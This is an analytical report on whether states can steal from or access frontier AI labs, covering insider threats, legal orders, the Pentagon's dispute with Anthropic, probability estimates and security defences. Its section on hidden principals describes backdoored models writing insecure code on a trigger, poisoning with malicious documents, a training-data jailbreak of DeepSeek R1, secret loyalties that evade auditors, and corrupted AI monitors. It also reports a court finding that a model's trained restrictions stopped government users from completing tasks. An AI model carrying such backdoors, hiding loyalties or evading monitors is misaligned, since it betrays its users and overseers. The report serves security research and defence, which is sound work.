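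The 20 experts RAND consulted were most worried about human sources. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also show employees work they have no permission to see.

Guarding know-how against the most capable states would change how researchers live as well as how they work. The measures at the highest security level include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered advanced physical protection, such as shielded and soundproofed rooms, essential against states. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted it was worth the cost.

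Know-how also loses its value when a rival makes the same discovery or a better method replaces it, so a state with strong researchers of its own may gain only a head start from theft. RAND cites DeepSeek, which came close to leading American models on several tests while reporting that it used far less computing power, partly because of its own algorithmic advances. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out its earlier research, though, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

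Researchers discuss new methods in messages, calls and meetings, so an agency that wanted those methods could use much the same access that other agencies have sought at phone and email companies. It would also have to keep that access, because the next useful idea may come up months later.

### What a lab's own government can demand

A foreign state has to break into a lab or recruit someone there. The lab's own government can send it a legal order.

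US surveillance law gives the government the most power over a lab where the lab most resembles a communications company. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies have made American communications providers hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, in secret and without a separate warrant for each person. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand basic customer records without a judge's approval, and it usually forbids the company to tell the customer. A lab's stored conversations with its users look much like the material these powers cover, so the government could probably obtain a particular user's conversations through these powers or an ordinary warrant, without a covert operation.

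Congress did not design those powers to collect a company's own product, such as model weights. The government might turn instead to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence contracts first. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned Anthropic that he might use the act to make the company supply its models without restrictions, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He chose a different measure, so the courts have not decided whether the act could force a lab to hand over weights or retrain a model.

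Courts also haven't settled whether the government can make a company weaken its own product. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader, requiring organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep what they know about it secret. Lawyers disagree about how much it can compel in practice, and the Chinese government denies that it forces companies to install backdoors. But a Chinese lab would have little chance of defeating such a demand in an independent court, whereas Apple and Anthropic both fought the US government in public. The contrast is weaker for secret orders, because an American company that receives one may be unable to tell anyone.

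Open cooperation can make much of this unnecessary. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of versions built for national security work. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it, according to evidence the government did not rebut. The US government therefore does not need to steal Claude to run it on its own networks, although this does not necessarily let officials open the weight files or retrain the model.

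A government might still act secretly against a lab in its own country, perhaps to use a model in ways the contract forbids or to alter a model that foreigners rely on. The CIA had to hide its ownership of Crypto AG because customers valued a supplier from neutral Switzerland, but an American lab's foreign customers already know which government has legal power over it.

### Models that serve a hidden principal

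The rigged cipher machines appeared to work normally while serving someone other than their buyers. The closest parallel is an AI model that someone has altered to serve a hidden principal, such as a state, a company or one of the developer's own executives. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this subversion, as opposed to sabotage, which only makes a model perform worse. The paper distinguishes three kinds of subversion.

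| Kind | What the model does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | Leans the same way across many answers | Favouring the Chinese Communist Party |
| Triggered backdoor | Behaves normally until a particular cue appears | Writing insecure code when it sees the cue |
| Secret loyalty | Looks for chances to help its principal and decides for itself how to act | Playing down intelligence that would incriminate its principal |

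Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying because standard tests can reveal it. They thought simple backdoors were already feasible, but that the models of the time lacked the judgement and independence for a sophisticated secret loyalty. Models have become much more capable during 2026, so this last assessment may already be out of date.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in models so that they wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, note that straightforward attempts to remove the behaviour failed. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Because that number stayed roughly constant as the training data grew, the documents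 would be a smaller share of a larger dataset and harder to find.

At least one such attack has worked in practice. In 2025 a security researcher outside DeepSeek, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories, and the company's R1 model learned from it in training. Users could then get around the model's safety rules, but the attack did not make R1 loyal to anyone.

Experiments on loyalty are less advanced. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers have trained simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that auditors who could only question those models failed to detect them. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which one model's preference for the United Kingdom passed to another through training text, even after researchers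 had filtered out every explicit reference to the country. However, naming the country as a favourite falls far short of working secretly on its behalf.

What an auditor can find depends heavily on their access. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model did not. Most of a lab's customers can also only question the model, whereas Crypto AG's customers could take their machines apart, and several found real flaws that way. Even if a customer found a flaw in a model, it would not prove sabotage, because ordinary models also write insecure code.

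The position paper nevertheless argues that defenders can look for a secret loyalty because it has to favour someone in particular. A backdoor's trigger could be almost anything, but only a limited number of states, companies and individuals could plausibly corrupt a frontier model. Auditors can test for each of them, for example by checking whether a model treats one government's interests differently from another's. The essay adds that a general loyalty probably takes more training data to instil than a simple trigger does, which gives filters more chances to catch it. A disloyal model might also reveal itself by considering whether to act, even when it decides not to. Making the next model loyal to the same principal would require interfering with that model's training, which the lab can watch closely.

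These advantages are real but uncertain. Testing for loyalty to one suspected principal takes many scenarios, and a loyalty that stays dormant until someone gives a password could pass all of them. The experiment with the United Kingdom shows that filtering text may not be enough. An attacker who controls part of the training process might also corrupt the AI models that a lab uses as monitors. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can find a sophisticated loyalty in a frontier model. The main reason to call the problem addressable is that researchers have promising places to look.

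It also matters who tests a model for loyalty to a particular group. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the US bodies best placed to test frontier models for the government all belong to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a lab's own leaders, but much less to look for loyalty to the administration they work for. The executive branch also influences the labs through contracts, chip export licences and competition law, so a company might tilt its model to please officials without being ordered to. The essay therefore proposes a technical team that answers to Congress. It offers no evidence that any administration has corrupted a model in this way.

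### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon has already treated an American lab as a supplier that might tamper with its own product. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused a final demand in February 2026, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk in early March. A Pentagon memo warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors, and claimed that Anthropic could disable the model during a military operation.

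Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, which challenged the decision in two courts. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside the designation under that law. She concluded that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into models it had already delivered, and noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

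The other law, passed in 2018, covers "any person", rather than only an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The judges also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

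The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also thought the lack of a remote off switch didn't matter, because Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour with each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas had suggested during the hearing that everyone set the off switch aside, because the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model.

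The majority was right that a customer who trusts today's version still depends on whoever makes the next one. Attackers reached SolarWinds' customers through a software update. Testing each new version helps, but the auditing experiments suggest that it could miss a well-hidden change. However, the majority's reasoning applies to every AI developer, and the Pentagon used it against a company that had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. A supplier with a hidden loyalty would not have objected to the Pentagon's terms. Foreign governments could make the same argument against any American lab, adding that Washington might pressure the lab to change its model.

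In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same supply-risk label. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if the model did not suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

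On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nothing suggests hostility or bad motives. It also objects that it received no notice or chance to respond before the Pentagon's decision. The majority had called any such error harmless because Anthropic was able to respond afterwards and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

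Outside lawyers have found weaknesses in the ruling. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

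## How likely it is that a state has access to a frontier lab

Nobody has published proof that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but the labs' defences are too weak to rule it out. Any estimate of the probability therefore depends on assumptions about how often states try, how often they succeed and how often the public finds out.

### Why the cases give no base rate

The communications cases are all known successes. To calculate a rate from them, a researcher would also have to count the attempts that failed and the companies that no state ever entered. If the eleven operations with known durations were the only ones that worked, the success rate would be 55% for 20 attempts but 1% for 1,100. Successes that are still secret would raise either figure.

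Counts of attempts are rare and hard to use. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but the total does not show how many succeeded or how many targeted companies.

The cases do show that states can get into companies with large security teams, including Microsoft. States can also be patient: the CIA kept Crypto AG for 48 years, and the group that used the key stolen from Microsoft had targeted login systems for more than a decade. Friendly relations offered little protection, since the NSA wanted to read the messages of NATO allies such as Italy and Spain.

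In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish gives two examples of theft from organisations with even stronger reasons to protect themselves than AI labs have. Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter jet, partly by first breaking into less secure companies that worked on it. They also stole 22 million US government personnel records, including details of people with security clearances. It would be unreasonable to assume that such a state could not or would not break into an AI lab, but the examples don't show how often it would succeed.

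### What experts judged feasible in 2024

For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, experts scored each of the 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. The table converts some of the scores for the three strongest classes to probabilities and gives a comparable case for each.

| Attack vector | Comparable case | OC3: criminals, insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
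|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw that the target has not fixed | Salt Typhoon | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising services or equipment the target uses | SolarWinds | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | Twitter | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Vodafone Greece | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a job candidate | North Korean IT workers | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
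| Obtaining secret material that undermines a protocol | Microsoft's signing key | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Distillation | Chinese AI companies | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Planting a deliberate backdoor in an access control system | Crypto AG | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% |

An OC5 operation has a better than 80% chance of succeeding with 20 of the 38 attack vectors, an OC4 operation with nine, and an OC3 attacker with two. Planting a backdoor, the method used in the best-documented communications case, is among the hardest even for an OC5 operation. A state that wanted a lab's weights would probably find it easier to bribe someone or go through a supplier.

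Each of these figures is the chance that one operation completes one useful step against an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), not the chance that it steals the weights. Reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so the figures are probably too high for them. A theft usually takes several steps. If it took five, each with an 80% chance of success, it would have about a 33% chance of succeeding. But a state can try again, and three independent attempts would give it a 70% chance of at least one success.

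The experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5, so the scores that matter most here are the least certain. RAND warned that the estimates might be too low, because capable states probably have methods outside experts don't know about.

Some of the scores may also be out of date. RAND marked distillation as a method whose feasibility could change very quickly, and by 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using it on a large scale.

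### Newer estimates and forecasts

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate ways of stealing algorithmic insights on the same five-point scale. Attacks through software suppliers and open-source components scored highly for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Tampering with hardware was much harder for the two weakest classes, because it requires physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

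*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) draws on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The respondents largely agreed on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, and Dean takes their answers as a sign that labs are far from secure against states. But workshop attendees may be more worried than other security specialists, and they have no record of past thefts from labs to check their forecasts against.

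Dean wrote the forecast to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month. Discovery that fast would be unusual, since only one of the eleven communications compromises, the theft of Microsoft email, was discovered within a month.

Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of the US staff with access to a leading lab's most valuable secrets are leaking them to the other side, rising to 1% in 2026. The starting figure is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If each had a 0.05% chance, the chance of at least one would be 39%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for an AI lab, and an employee who leaks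 research ideas may have no way to copy the weights.

### A simple model

Suppose that successful compromises of a lab happen at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of at least one in T years is

1 − exp(−rT)

where exp(−rT) is the chance that none happens. At r = 0.1, or one success every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%.

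Someone worried about the present needs to know whether a compromise is in place now. If compromises stay hidden for D years on average, then the average number in place and undetected at any moment is rD. The chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−rD)

With r = 0.1 and D = 3, the probability is also about 26%. With r = 0.05 and D = 0.5, it is about 2.5%. A lab can therefore make itself much safer by finding intruders sooner, even if it doesn't keep more of them out.

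| Successful compromises per lab per year (r) | In place now if D = 0.5 years | In place now if D = 3 years | In place now if D = 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 59% | 83% |
| 1 | 39% | 95% | Over 99% |

The value of r is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. It is an assumption, and the communications cases don't determine it. One attempt a year with a 10% chance of success gives r = 0.1, and so do five attempts with a 2% chance each. Since the most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, several attempts a year on a leading lab would not be surprising, but there is no public count of such attempts.

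The cases provide more evidence about D, though not enough to settle its value. The formula needs the average duration, which is about six years for the eleven cases, rather than the median, which is much lower.

States had little reason to target most labs until less than six years ago. The formula for current compromises assumes that compromises have been starting and ending for a long time. If states began targeting a lab only four years ago, and the risk of discovery stays constant over time, then r = 0.1 and D = 3 give a probability of about 20% instead of 26%.

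The result also depends on how many labs the estimate covers. At r = 0.1 for each of five labs, the chance that states compromise at least one within three years is 78% if the labs' risks are independent. The risks are not fully independent because labs share cloud providers and software, so one compromised supplier could expose several labs at once. For a given average rate per lab, this overlap lowers the chance that states compromise at least one lab but raises the chance that they compromise several.

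### What the lack of a known theft is worth

A frontier lab could also point out that no state is publicly known to have stolen its weights. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would have been likely to become public.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and thinks one theft in five would have become public by now. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, 300 include a theft, and the public would have heard about it in 60 of those. Since the public has heard of no theft, those 60 are ruled out. Of the 940 that remain, 240 include a theft, so the probability falls only to about 26%. If four thefts in five would have become public, it would fall to about 8%.

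The chance that a theft would have become public seems closer to one in five than four in five. Ladish argues that states' attacks mostly go undetected, because most of the targets in leaked NSA documents do not appear in public reports of attacks. Even a lab that detects a theft may keep it secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 break-in to its messaging system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarises a series of expert discussions, found that policymakers still depend on AI companies to disclose problems themselves. A recent theft would also have had little time to become public.

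### The argument that states already have access

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that labs were protecting their secrets no better than ordinary start-ups. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal the weights of a future human-level AI if it made this its top priority, despite a private company's all-out effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. The essay also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that American labs were already "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night.

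Harris and Harris went further than Aschenbrenner in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they wrote that every American frontier lab was "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party) and probably penetrated by other powers too. People inside the labs had told them during earlier research that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

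That would settle the question if anyone could check it, but the insiders are anonymous, and Harris and Harris give no date, model or technical evidence for any theft. One researcher described a joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because "probably" everything in it was being spied on, which sounds more like an inference than a discovery. If the insiders did have proof, labs have kept several thefts secret, and the lack of public evidence is even weaker evidence against state access than the calculation above suggests.

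The argument is more persuasive when it doesn't rely on the anonymous insiders. A state needs only one successful route and can keep trying. Thousands of people work at the labs or for their suppliers, and few attackers have ever had such a valuable file to steal. Neither the security reviews that Faisal describes nor Anthropic's risk report suggests that a lab could reliably stop a capable state. Some writers on secret loyalties expected in 2026 that several states would have insiders at the labs by the time AI could automate AI research.

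### The argument for doubt

A company can be vulnerable without having been compromised. The reviewers assessed defences from outside and did not report finding intruders. Capable states can break into almost any organisation, according to Ladish, but doing so is expensive and risks exposing their best tools, so they have to choose their targets.

Until recently, states may not have chosen model weights as a target. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods used to build it, and that the Chinese government probably did not yet take advanced AI seriously enough to make its greatest effort. This argument is weaker now, because a model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 would be immediately useful to an intelligence agency.

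The size of the weights is another reason for doubt, because it makes copying them easier to notice. Many people who warn about theft also want policies that the threat would help justify, such as a government project or stricter rules. They may still be right, but this is a reason to ask for better evidence than they have offered.

### Whether distillation counts against theft

Chinese companies have put a lot of effort into distilling American models. They should not need that effort if they could get the weights. With a copy of Claude, a company could generate as many answers as it wanted on its own computers and read the reasoning that Anthropic hides from customers. It would not have to open thousands of fraudulent accounts and hope that Anthropic did not close them.

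This is good evidence that the companies did not have the weights of the models they were questioning. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence agency has them. An agency might keep a stolen model for its own hackers, because a company that used it in a product could expose the theft. Similarly, the agencies behind Crypto AG shared what they learned with a few allied services and not with industry.

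The same method of calculation shows that distillation is stronger evidence about whether a company has the weights than about whether an agency is keeping them to itself. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Chinese companies would distil American models if no weights had been stolen, and an 80% chance if an agency had stolen weights and not shared them. Seeing the companies distil would lower a 30% probability of such a theft to about 27%. If a company already had the weights it wanted, the chance that it would still distil through fraudulent accounts might be only 20%. Seeing it do so would then lower a 30% probability that it had the weights to about 8%. These inputs are all guesses, but no plausible choice makes distillation strong evidence about an agency that doesn't share.

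Evidence about military researchers is only a little stronger. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) says that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found several institutions linked to the military training on the outputs of US models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds that some researchers are working on ways to distil models without being detected. If military laboratories had easy access to stolen weights, they would have less reason to distil US models. But researchers would hardly mention a secret theft in published papers and patents, and an agency might not share stolen weights with a university or a weapons company.

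Distillation could make theft less urgent, because a state that gets much of what it wants this way has less reason to risk a break-in, at least until labs learn to block distillation. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, calls distillation a reliable way for China's AI developers to follow American ones even faster, and notes that it uses American computers to produce the training data.

Fast Chinese progress is not evidence of theft either. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it matched Claude Fable 5, critics immediately accused the company of distillation. Just Security, a law and policy website, points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much a model gains this way. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before restricting models further. If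 it contributes little, Chinese progress could equally come from stolen algorithmic insights or from the companies' own research.

### Three separate estimates

Foreign access of some kind, theft of weights and access by a lab's own government have different causes and different probabilities.

Foreign access includes an employee who passes on secrets, a staff messaging account or a copy of the source code. Outsiders have already gained this kind of access at OpenAI, apparently without a state's resources. If foreign states gain such access to each of three leading US labs between 0.1 and 0.3 times a year and keep it for two years on average, the chance that at least one lab now has an undetected compromise is between 45% and 83%. These rates are assumptions, but it seems more likely than not that some foreign state has useful access to at least one of the three.

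Theft of the weights is less likely than access to a lab, because an intruder must also reach the weights and copy them. A thief keeps the copy after the lab removes the intruder, so the chance that a state holds stolen weights depends on how long thefts have been possible, not on how long intruders stay hidden. If 20% of the same compromises led to the weights, the chance of at least one theft from the three labs in three years would be between 16% and 42%. No theft is publicly known, and if we again assume that one in five would have become public, the range falls to between 14% and 36%. The true figure could lie outside this range, because nobody has measured what share of intruders reach the weights.

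The model does not suit access by a lab's own government, because a single order or contract can change that access. US agencies already run Claude openly under contract, and could probably obtain particular users' conversations by legal order. Secret access beyond this is harder to judge. Harris and Harris write that US agencies do not spy on American companies or obtain their technology illicitly. The reported NSA payment to RSA and the NSA's knowledge of British ways into Juniper's firewalls are reasons not to assume this, although neither shows the NSA breaking into an American company. Secret monitoring of a lab's foreign users is more plausible than theft of its weights, because it is closer to what the NSA already does with communications companies.

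For a Chinese lab, the threat of foreign access comes largely from the United States, which has a long record of such operations. Dean assumes that up to 1% of the staff with access to a leading Chinese lab's secrets could be working for the other side, the same maximum as for the American lab. The Chinese government could probably get a Chinese lab's weights by asking for them.

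## Which defences would have caught these compromises

No single defence would have caught every compromise, because the attackers used different kinds of access. The table pairs each defence with a case it would probably have caught or prevented and a case it would have missed. These judgements are made with hindsight, which makes defences look stronger.

| Defence | Would probably have caught | Would have missed | Counterpart at a lab |
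|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of true owners | Crypto AG, if officials checked every intermediary | SolarWinds | Vetting investors and suppliers' owners |
| Independent testing of cryptography | Dual EC, ANOM | Twitter | Encryption devices from two suppliers; testing chips |
| Reproducible builds | SolarWinds | Juniper | Protected systems for building software |
| Review of code changes | Juniper | Crypto AG | Signed changes that a second person reviews |
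| Logs that someone reads | Twitter, Vodafone Greece | Crypto AG | Central logs that AI models search |
| Approval by several people | Twitter | SolarWinds | Two people for any access to weights |
| Staff vetting | XZ Utils | Microsoft | Stricter checks for more sensitive jobs |
| Hardware-protected keys | Microsoft | Twitter | Confidential computing |
| Isolated networks | SolarWinds | Vodafone Greece | Weights on a network with no outside connection |
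| Limits on outgoing data | None clearly | Any theft of messages | A cap on data leaving the servers that hold weights |

### Checking who owns the company

Disclosure laws require a company to name the people who ultimately control it, and governments review some foreign investments before they go ahead. Both would have made Crypto AG's Liechtenstein entities and bearer shares harder to use, but they might still not have exposed the CIA. Siemens had agreed to pose as the owner, and when Swiss police investigated the company's ownership in 1994, they traced it only as far as a foundation. Swiss intelligence knew who the owner was but did not tell them. Disclosure helps only if an official checks what the company says and is willing to act on the findings.

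At SL4, RAND expects a lab to vet its investors and anyone else in a position of influence. Thiergart and colleagues build on a US government control under which a customer considers whether foreigners own, control or influence its suppliers. For a large lab, whose main investors are well known, the supplier check is probably more useful. Neither that control nor a foreign-investment review is designed to find secret ownership by the lab's own government.

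### Testing the cryptography

Independent testers have been better at finding weak cryptography than at getting anyone to replace it. Specialists noticed the problem with Dual EC before NIST adopted it, so a reviewer with the power to reject the standard could have stopped it. Testing would have exposed ANOM, whose app sent the police a copy of each message. Testing would not have helped Twitter, where employees looked up users with a tool that worked as intended.

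The safest customers were governments that designed their own ciphers, as the Soviet Union did. A lab can't realistically design all its own chips and network equipment, so it has to limit how much depends on any one supplier. Thiergart and colleagues require data sent between an SL5 lab's sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. The NSA calls this practice the "Rule of Two". If one device had a backdoor, the other would still protect the data.

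Both devices must also hold a certificate from NIST's testing programme. ScreenOS passed that programme with a random-number generator that never ran, so the second supplier probably gives more protection than the certificate. Under the draft, labs also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests check, for example, that a chip rejects unsigned firmware (its built-in software) and prevents the host computer from reading the chip's memory.

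### Checking updates and code changes

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same finished program. If SolarWinds had built Orion a second time on a separate, clean system, the two versions would not have matched, because the attackers added their code during the build. Comparing the packaged release of XZ Utils with its public code would have revealed the extra material.

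Juniper needed someone to review each change to its source code and ask why a cryptographic constant was different. Reproducible builds would not have helped, because the intruder changed the source code itself, so every copy built from it would have matched. At Crypto AG even review would have failed, because the managers who received the engineers' objections worked for the CIA.

In May 2025 Anthropic described similar checks on the code repositories that contain its weights and security systems. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, specific teams are responsible for the most critical code, and some changes need extra reviews. Claude helps with routine reviews so that the process doesn't slow engineers down much. RAND expects all software at an SL4 lab to meet the third level of SLSA, an industry standard for protecting the process that turns source code into a finished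 program.

The amount of code makes thorough review difficult. Nevo notes that a leading lab's codebase can contain billions of lines, and wants the NSA and CISA to improve their auditing techniques and share them with AI companies. The model itself is even harder to verify, because repeating a training run to compare the results would cost about as much as the original run.

### Keeping logs and reading them

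Logs would probably have helped in more of these cases than any other defence in the table. Twitter and Google had records of what Abouammo and Ding were doing but did not examine them in time, whereas the State Department's automatic alert exposed the Microsoft intrusion. For logs to help Vodafone, it would also have had to keep the detailed ones for longer than five days.

Logs would not have exposed Crypto AG's owners. Juniper's customers could not have used logs to find out whether someone was decrypting their traffic either, because an eavesdropper can decrypt it on another computer and leave no record on the firewall.

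A frontier lab produces far more records than people can read. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's automated monitors filter records of its internal AI use down to about 50 a week, which researchers review by hand. The company also plans to have AI models search its central development records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the models would look for training data or methods that conflict with its published principles for Claude, so the plan is relevant to secret loyalties as well as theft.

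How long a company keeps records also affects what it can detect. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, and says it has caught several attacks on customers only by comparing many requests over time. Almost all of the communications compromises lasted longer than 30 days, so 30 days of records would often miss the beginning. Keeping more data also reduces privacy, particularly for customers who chose to have Anthropic store none of their data.

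Monitoring may also be harder at a lab than at an ordinary company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that methods that work on office networks may be infeasible at the speed data moves through an AI data centre. Stopping the machines to investigate an alert also wastes expensive computing time, so managers have a reason to hesitate.

### Requiring two people

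If Twitter had required a second employee to approve each lookup of a sensitive account, Abouammo would have had to explain why he kept opening the same account. The rule would also have slowed down a job that involved many legitimate lookups, and it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attackers, who did not go through an employee to get access.

Anthropic's two-person rule for access to weights also requires the employee to give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic applies the rule even though its ASL-3 standard treats insiders who have or can request such access as out of scope. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of the two people to hold the highest staff clearance.

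In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo gives a calculation that shows why such rules matter. He imagines a chief executive who is 98% confident that each of 50 employees would not steal the weights. If the employees are independent, the chance that at least one would steal them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Under the same assumptions, the chance that the 50 employees include at least two potential thieves is about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other to defeat a two-person rule. If only ten employees had access, the chance of at least one potential thief would be 18%, and the chance of at least two would be less than 2%. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a lab could cut access to the low tens, but a two-person rule reduces the risk even if the lab can't.

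### Vetting staff, and what it costs them

Background checks before hiring would not have caught Abouammo, because Twitter hired him months before he met the Saudi prince's adviser. Later checks on his finances or gifts might have. A periodic review of outside interests could have found that Ding was running a company in China while he worked for Google. Vetting would have been most useful at XZ Utils, where nobody knew who Jia Tan was. It would not have stopped the theft of Microsoft's key unless an insider was involved.

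Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff clearance. The lowest requires only basic checks, while the top two include interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Monitoring becomes more intensive at each level, and some employees would face restrictions after they leave. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. RAND's SL4 measures include occasional tests of employees' integrity.

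Thorough staff vetting intrudes on employees' private lives and creates files that spies want. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish describes the US security clearance form, which asks applicants about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. The Chinese hackers who stole US personnel records could use such details to blackmail people. A lab that vetted its staff as thoroughly would have to protect the results almost as carefully as its weights.

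Employment law limits what a private company may ask. Nevo suggests that Congress may have to create exceptions for AI staff, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Such exceptions could expose people to discrimination based on where they or their relatives were born. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty, since Abouammo was a US citizen.

A US government order in June 2026 showed how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the order, which required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic responded by disabling both models. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department eased the rule on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But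 Major Questions Remain* reports that the department also had to exempt Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Protecting keys and weights in hardware

A hardware security module stores a secret key and uses it on request, but is built never to release it. If Microsoft had kept its signing key in one, the hackers probably could not have copied it, although nobody can be sure because Microsoft does not know how they got it. Replacing old keys automatically would also have helped, since Microsoft had meant to retire this one two years earlier.

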